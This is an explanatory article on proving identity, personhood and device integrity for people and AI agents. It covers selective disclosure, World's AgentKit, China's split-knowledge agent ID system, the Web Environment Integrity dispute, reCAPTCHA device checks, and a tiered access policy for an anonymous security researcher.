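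The consequences of failing a check depend on how the service responds. Anthropic allows retries and offers a contact form, but Techzine found it unclear what happens to users who refuse the check, and suggested they could face anything from extra safety filters to a complete block.

### Proving a single fact

A shop that sells alcohol needs to know that a customer is old enough, but a driver's licence also shows the customer's name and address. Selective disclosure lets a digital wallet prove one fact and hide the rest. One common method works like this:

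1. The issuer, such as a government, computes a hash of each fact together with a random number: *d* = *H*(random number ‖ fact).
2. It signs the list of hashes and gives the signed list, the facts and the random numbers to the holder's wallet.
3. To prove one fact, the wallet sends the signed list, that fact and its random number.
4. The service recomputes the hash, finds it in the list and checks the issuer's signature.

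Without the random numbers, the service could uncover a hidden birth date by hashing every possible date. For the June order, Anthropic could have used a proof of this kind to confirm that a user was American without learning the user's name, although every user would still have needed such a proof.

This method protects anonymity better than it prevents linking. He and colleagues point out that in the formats planned for the European Union's digital identity wallet, a credential carries the same issuer's signature each time the holder presents it. A government that issued the credential can therefore identify the holder if it sees the signature a shop received, and two shops can compare signatures to tell whether they dealt with the same person. EU law forbids issuers from obtaining data that would let them track people this way without permission, but the formats don't prevent it. Anonymous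 credentials, which build on ideas the cryptographer David Chaum published in 1985, can avoid the problem because the wallet proves it has a valid signature without showing it.

### Proving that someone is one real person

A personhood credential proves even less. Adler and colleagues proposed the idea in *Personhood credentials* (2024), which *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) cites. An issuer checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials. The holder can then show a website that they passed this check, without giving a name or letting websites link their accounts.

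To do both, the wallet can keep a secret number *k* that the issuer has certified, and compute a different pseudonym for each website:

*n* = *H*(*k* ‖ website's name)

The wallet sends *n* with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the wallet computed *n* from a certified secret *k* without revealing anything else about *k*. If the holder tries to open a second account on the same website, *n* is the same and the website detects the duplicate. On another website *n* is different, and nobody can match the two without *k*.

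Proof that a different real person is behind each account is very useful against bulk abuse. Someone who wants 1,000 tickets from a sale that allows one per person needs 1,000 people to cooperate. The proof does little against a thief who wants one company's invoices, because the thief is also a real person. People can also rent out their credentials, as they do with verified accounts. The proof also contains no evidence about the device.

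### Proof of personhood for agents in 2026

World already offers something close to this for agents through a toolkit called AgentKit. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit* lists Claude Code, Codex and Cursor among the agents it supports. Browserbase's *AgentKit by Tools for Humanity* describes how one service uses it. Browserbase rents out browsers that agents control over the internet, and it reserves a better kind, which bot-blocking companies recognise, for agents with a person behind them:

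1. The operator visits an Orb, World's iris-scanning device, for a one-time check that they are a unique human.
2. The operator registers a cryptocurrency wallet in a public register, which links the wallet to a verified human without naming them.
3. Before each session, the agent signs a message with the wallet's key. The message contains the address it is contacting and expires quickly, so nobody can replay it for long.
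4. Browserbase checks the signature and the register, and gives the agent the better browser.

A paying agent still gets a standard browser if its proof is missing or invalid. This is a good way for a low-risk service to handle missing proof, because people without an Orb nearby get somewhat lower-quality service but keep their access.

Using the same wallet to pay for sessions and prove personhood, which Browserbase presents as an advantage, weakens the operator's privacy. Payments on a public blockchain are visible to anyone, so the wallet becomes a lasting pseudonym, and a cryptocurrency exchange that checked the operator's ID may know whose it is. Unchained describes a setup in which the user generates an API key to connect the agent. If that key works for anyone who holds it, as most API keys do, malware that copies it can pass as an agent with a verified human behind it.

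Few people may be able to use such proofs. In April, Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported that World had struggled to get everyday internet users to sign up. By October its app was available in more than 150 countries, but EconoTimes notes that users still needed an Orb to prove they were unique humans. Without one, they can use a phone for a quick check that they are present, or a government document to prove an attribute such as age or nationality.

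### China's split-knowledge design

He and colleagues describe a national system that hides the identity of an agent's operator from every business the agent deals with, but allows the state to discover it. Their paper appeared before the public launch, which they expected in the third quarter of 2026, and contains no operating figures. They work for the companies and agencies involved, and the lead author's company holds shares in the joint venture that runs the platform.

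The design divides the link between person and agent among agencies, so that none of them holds all of it:

| Party | What it holds | What it doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | The person's real identity and a reference number | Which agents the person has |
| State Information Center (SIC) | The same reference number, and the agents linked to it | The person's name |
| China's internet registry, CNNIC | Each agent's public address and key | Who is behind the agent |
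| The service that the agent calls | The agent's address, and proof that some verified person is behind it | The person's name, the reference number and their other agents |

Binding an agent to a person takes several steps:

1. The person opens the SIC's application, which sends them to the ministry's identity service for a face and liveness check.
2. The ministry returns a reference number and confirms that the person is real. The number is always the same for this person at the SIC, but different at any other organisation.
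3. The SIC issues the person a digital identifier. They never have to repeat the identity check, however many agents they add.
4. The person installs the SIC's connector on their own computer. The agent has a key pair, and the SIC signs a credential that ties its public key to the person's identifier.
5. When a service demands it, the agent uses this credential to make a fresh proof for each call. The service checks the proof and keeps a record.

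To identify the person behind an agent, a legal authority must first compel the SIC to hand over the agent's reference number, then compel the ministry to match that number to a name. A hacker or dishonest employee at only one agency gets half of the link between the agent and the name. A service has no names to leak or sell. These are advantages over Anthropic's arrangement, in which one contractor holds the passport scans.

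The paper acknowledges that the SIC can combine everything it knows about one person's agents into a single profile, "one compelled disclosure away from a name", because the reference number never changes. Using a new number for each agent would prevent this but make it harder to cut off all of a person's agents at once. Services can also compare records, since an agent has the same public address everywhere. The resulting profile would not include a name, but if the agent books one family's medical appointments, the profile would soon identify the family. If an agent starts helpers that share its connector, they also share its key, so nobody can tell from the signatures which of them acted.

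Nothing technical stops the state from compelling both agencies, with or without good reason. The person receives no notice. Each agency may log its own step, but nobody can currently combine the two logs to check for abuse. He and colleagues explicitly withdraw any claim that every identification is auditable, but they later call the path "auditable" when comparing their design with Europe's. Only the earlier, weaker statement fits the mechanism.

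They also concede that a cryptographic version would resist abuse better. It would split a key among several parties, and nobody could identify a person until enough of those parties cooperated. They chose the weaker method because the ministry's service already used it, and because the state would probably appoint the key holders anyway.

Human rights groups object to that existing service, which China introduced in July 2025. Shane Yi, a researcher at CHRD, a network of Chinese activists, argues in *China Introduces National Cyber ID Amid Privacy Concerns* (2025) that it strengthens state surveillance and that officials can in effect erase people from the internet by revoking their certificates. The SIC has a similar power in the agent system, where it can blocklist a person's agents at the formal request of authorised government agencies, without knowing who the person is. He and colleagues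 say that nobody has settled how that person could appeal. Using the system is voluntary for now, but operators will have little choice but to use it if enough services demand the proof.

He and colleagues suggest asking whether the state or businesses pose the greater threat to the operator's privacy. Their design is defensible only if businesses are the greater threat and courts constrain the state in practice. They decline to say whether China meets those conditions, but a dissident there would say it does not.

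China is also issuing agent IDs under a separate scheme, set out in new national guidance standards, whose stated purpose is traceability. In July, Wang and Xia (2026) reported more than 2,000 identity codes for agents in key industries in *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布*, a state television report on "ID cards for AI".

### The dispute over Web Environment Integrity

The clearest argument about checking devices on the open web concerned people rather than agents. In 2023 Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would let any website ask a visitor's browser for a token containing a signed verdict on the browser and device. A trusted component on the device, typically from the maker of the operating system, would sign the verdict, and the website would decide what to do with it.

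Google had sensible uses in mind. According to 9to5Google, these included detecting fake engagement on social media, bulk account creation, phishing apps, cheating in games, and compromised devices that put users' data at risk.

Opponents thought websites would use the tokens to decide which software people may run. On the developers' mailing list, one described a web that works only on attested hardware as a war on general-purpose computing. Wiser (2023), defending the proposal in *Intent to Prototype*, replied that he had "the same concerns" and that one of the proposal's explicit goals was to let people keep browsing without attestation. Educated Guesswork's *The endpoint of Web Environment Integrity is a closed Web* makes the same objection as the opponents and lists Mozilla, Brave and the Electronic Frontier Foundation as other critics.

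Wiser's reply describes a goal for browsers, which doesn't bind websites. Suppose 99% of a shop's visitors can supply a token, and blocking the rest would remove most of its fraud. The shop may accept losing that 1%. If most websites do the same, people who can't supply a token lose access to most of the web, even if no company intends that.

A browser could enforce the goal by withholding the token at random from, say, one genuine visit in ten, so a website that required tokens would turn away a tenth of its customers. But a missing token would then be much weaker evidence of a bot. If one visit in 100 comes from a bot and no bot has a token, a visit without one has only about a 9% chance of being a bot. That justifies an extra check but not a refusal. The two aims conflict, because making the signal reliable enough for websites to refuse people also allows websites to exclude them.

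Google dropped the proposal on 2 November 2023. Its Android team planned a narrower experiment for web pages shown inside apps. Rick, who had helped design the review process for new browser features, replied on the list that the process was meant to be "safe to fail".

Apple had already released something similar, called Private Access Tokens. *Google Abandons Web Environment Integrity API* (Tsai, 2023) quotes a report by Thomas Claburn that these tokens raise some of the same concerns but are arguably less worrying, because far fewer people use Safari than Chrome. As in the example of the shop, a website can't realistically require evidence that most of its visitors can't supply.

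### Why company laptops are different

A company that checks the developer's laptop before granting access to the invoice database can answer most of these objections. It owns the laptop, so it isn't restricting what people run on their own property. It gives an acceptable machine to everyone who needs one, so the check excludes no employee. It chooses its own verifier and can make exceptions. The check controls access only to the company's own systems, so a developer who fails it can still use the rest of the web.

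The reply is weaker when fewer of those conditions hold. A freelancer has to supply their own machine, so a company that accepts only certain operating systems is deciding what the freelancer may run on it. An AI company that requires organisation-controlled devices for a restricted model, as Anthropic does for its two higher cybersecurity tiers, is applying an employer's rule to people it doesn't employ. This may be justified for a model that can write exploits, but it would be hard to justify for an ordinary chatbot, particularly if all the leading providers did the same.

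### Phone checks return through reCAPTCHA

Google has since brought device checks back to the web through reCAPTCHA, a service many websites use to tell people from bots. It has a new challenge called mobile verification. Android Authority's *Google's next-gen reCAPTCHA system could spell trouble for de-Googled phones* (May 2026) reported that the user scans a QR code with a phone, and that an Android phone needs a recent version of Google Play Services, Google's background software. Android phones without it fail the check by default.

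The check also applies to desktop computers. *reCAPTCHA Mobile Verification is bringing the Play Integrity API to desktops*, a post on the forum of GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, objects that people using Windows or another system would need an iPhone or a Google-certified Android phone to pass. It also complains that banks and governments increasingly require apps that can insist on an approved device. This is especially galling for GrapheneOS users, who often chose their system for its security.

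So far the rule is less strict than those reports suggest. By July, Google described the challenge as experimental and offered visual and audio alternatives to anyone who couldn't complete it. It could still become the gatekeeping that critics feared in 2023 if Google removes those alternatives or if websites treat people who use them as suspicious.

### An anonymous researcher on an unsupported system

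Suppose a security researcher studies spyware that a government uses against journalists. The researcher must stay anonymous, runs an operating system that no vendor recognises, and wants an AI agent to help analyse the spyware and the flaws it exploits. Both AI companies ask individuals for a government ID before they relax their cybersecurity safeguards, so this researcher would have to work under the standard safeguards.

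The researcher can still prove quite a lot:

- **The same person is back.** A hardware key works with any system whose browser supports it, and needs no name.
- **They are one real person.** An Orb check would show this, though World distributes its app through Apple's and Google's stores, so the researcher may need a second phone.
- **They have done this work before.** If they signed earlier vulnerability reports with a private key, they can sign a fresh challenge with the same key. This links the new account to an old pseudonym, so they keep their anonymity but give up some freedom from linking.
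- **Somebody reliable knows them.** A university or a company that runs rewards for reporting flaws could check their identity, keep the name, and sign a statement vouching for them. The AI company would know what the account did but not whose it was.

The last arrangement resembles the Chinese design, except that the researcher chooses who holds the name. It still fails if a court can compel both organisations, so the researcher should pick one outside the reach of the government they are investigating.

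The laptop is a harder case because the verifier has no reference values for its operating system. The result is therefore "unrecognised", which doesn't mean the laptop is infected. The risk depends on why the system is unsupported. A hardened system with weekly updates may be safer than the developer's laptop, but one that stopped getting updates years ago is a danger to the account, whoever owns it.

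An AI company can get around much of this by supplying the machine. The agent would run on the company's own server with no connection to the outside, and the researcher would use the laptop only to give instructions and read results. Malware on the laptop could still misuse the session, but it couldn't turn the agent on a stranger's network. A reasonable policy might look like this:

| Request | Evidence | Decision |
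|---|---|---|
| Explain a published flaw | An ordinary login | Allow |
| Analyse spyware or search public code for flaws | A hardware key, and proof of past work or of being one person | Allow, with a cap on total use |
| Write an exploit to confirm a flaw | A hardware key, proof of past work, and a third party that knows the researcher | Allow only on the company's isolated server |
| Attack a live system | All of these, and signed permission from the system's owner | Refuse if anything is missing |

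The third row is the most debatable. The researcher could copy the finished exploit off the screen and use it anywhere, and the company would have no name to give the police. Proof of past work makes that less likely, but an attacker with a long, respectable pseudonymous record would still pass. A company that can't accept this risk should let the agent confirm the flaw on the server and report the result without releasing the code. The researcher would then get most of what they need to warn the spyware's targets without having to show a passport.
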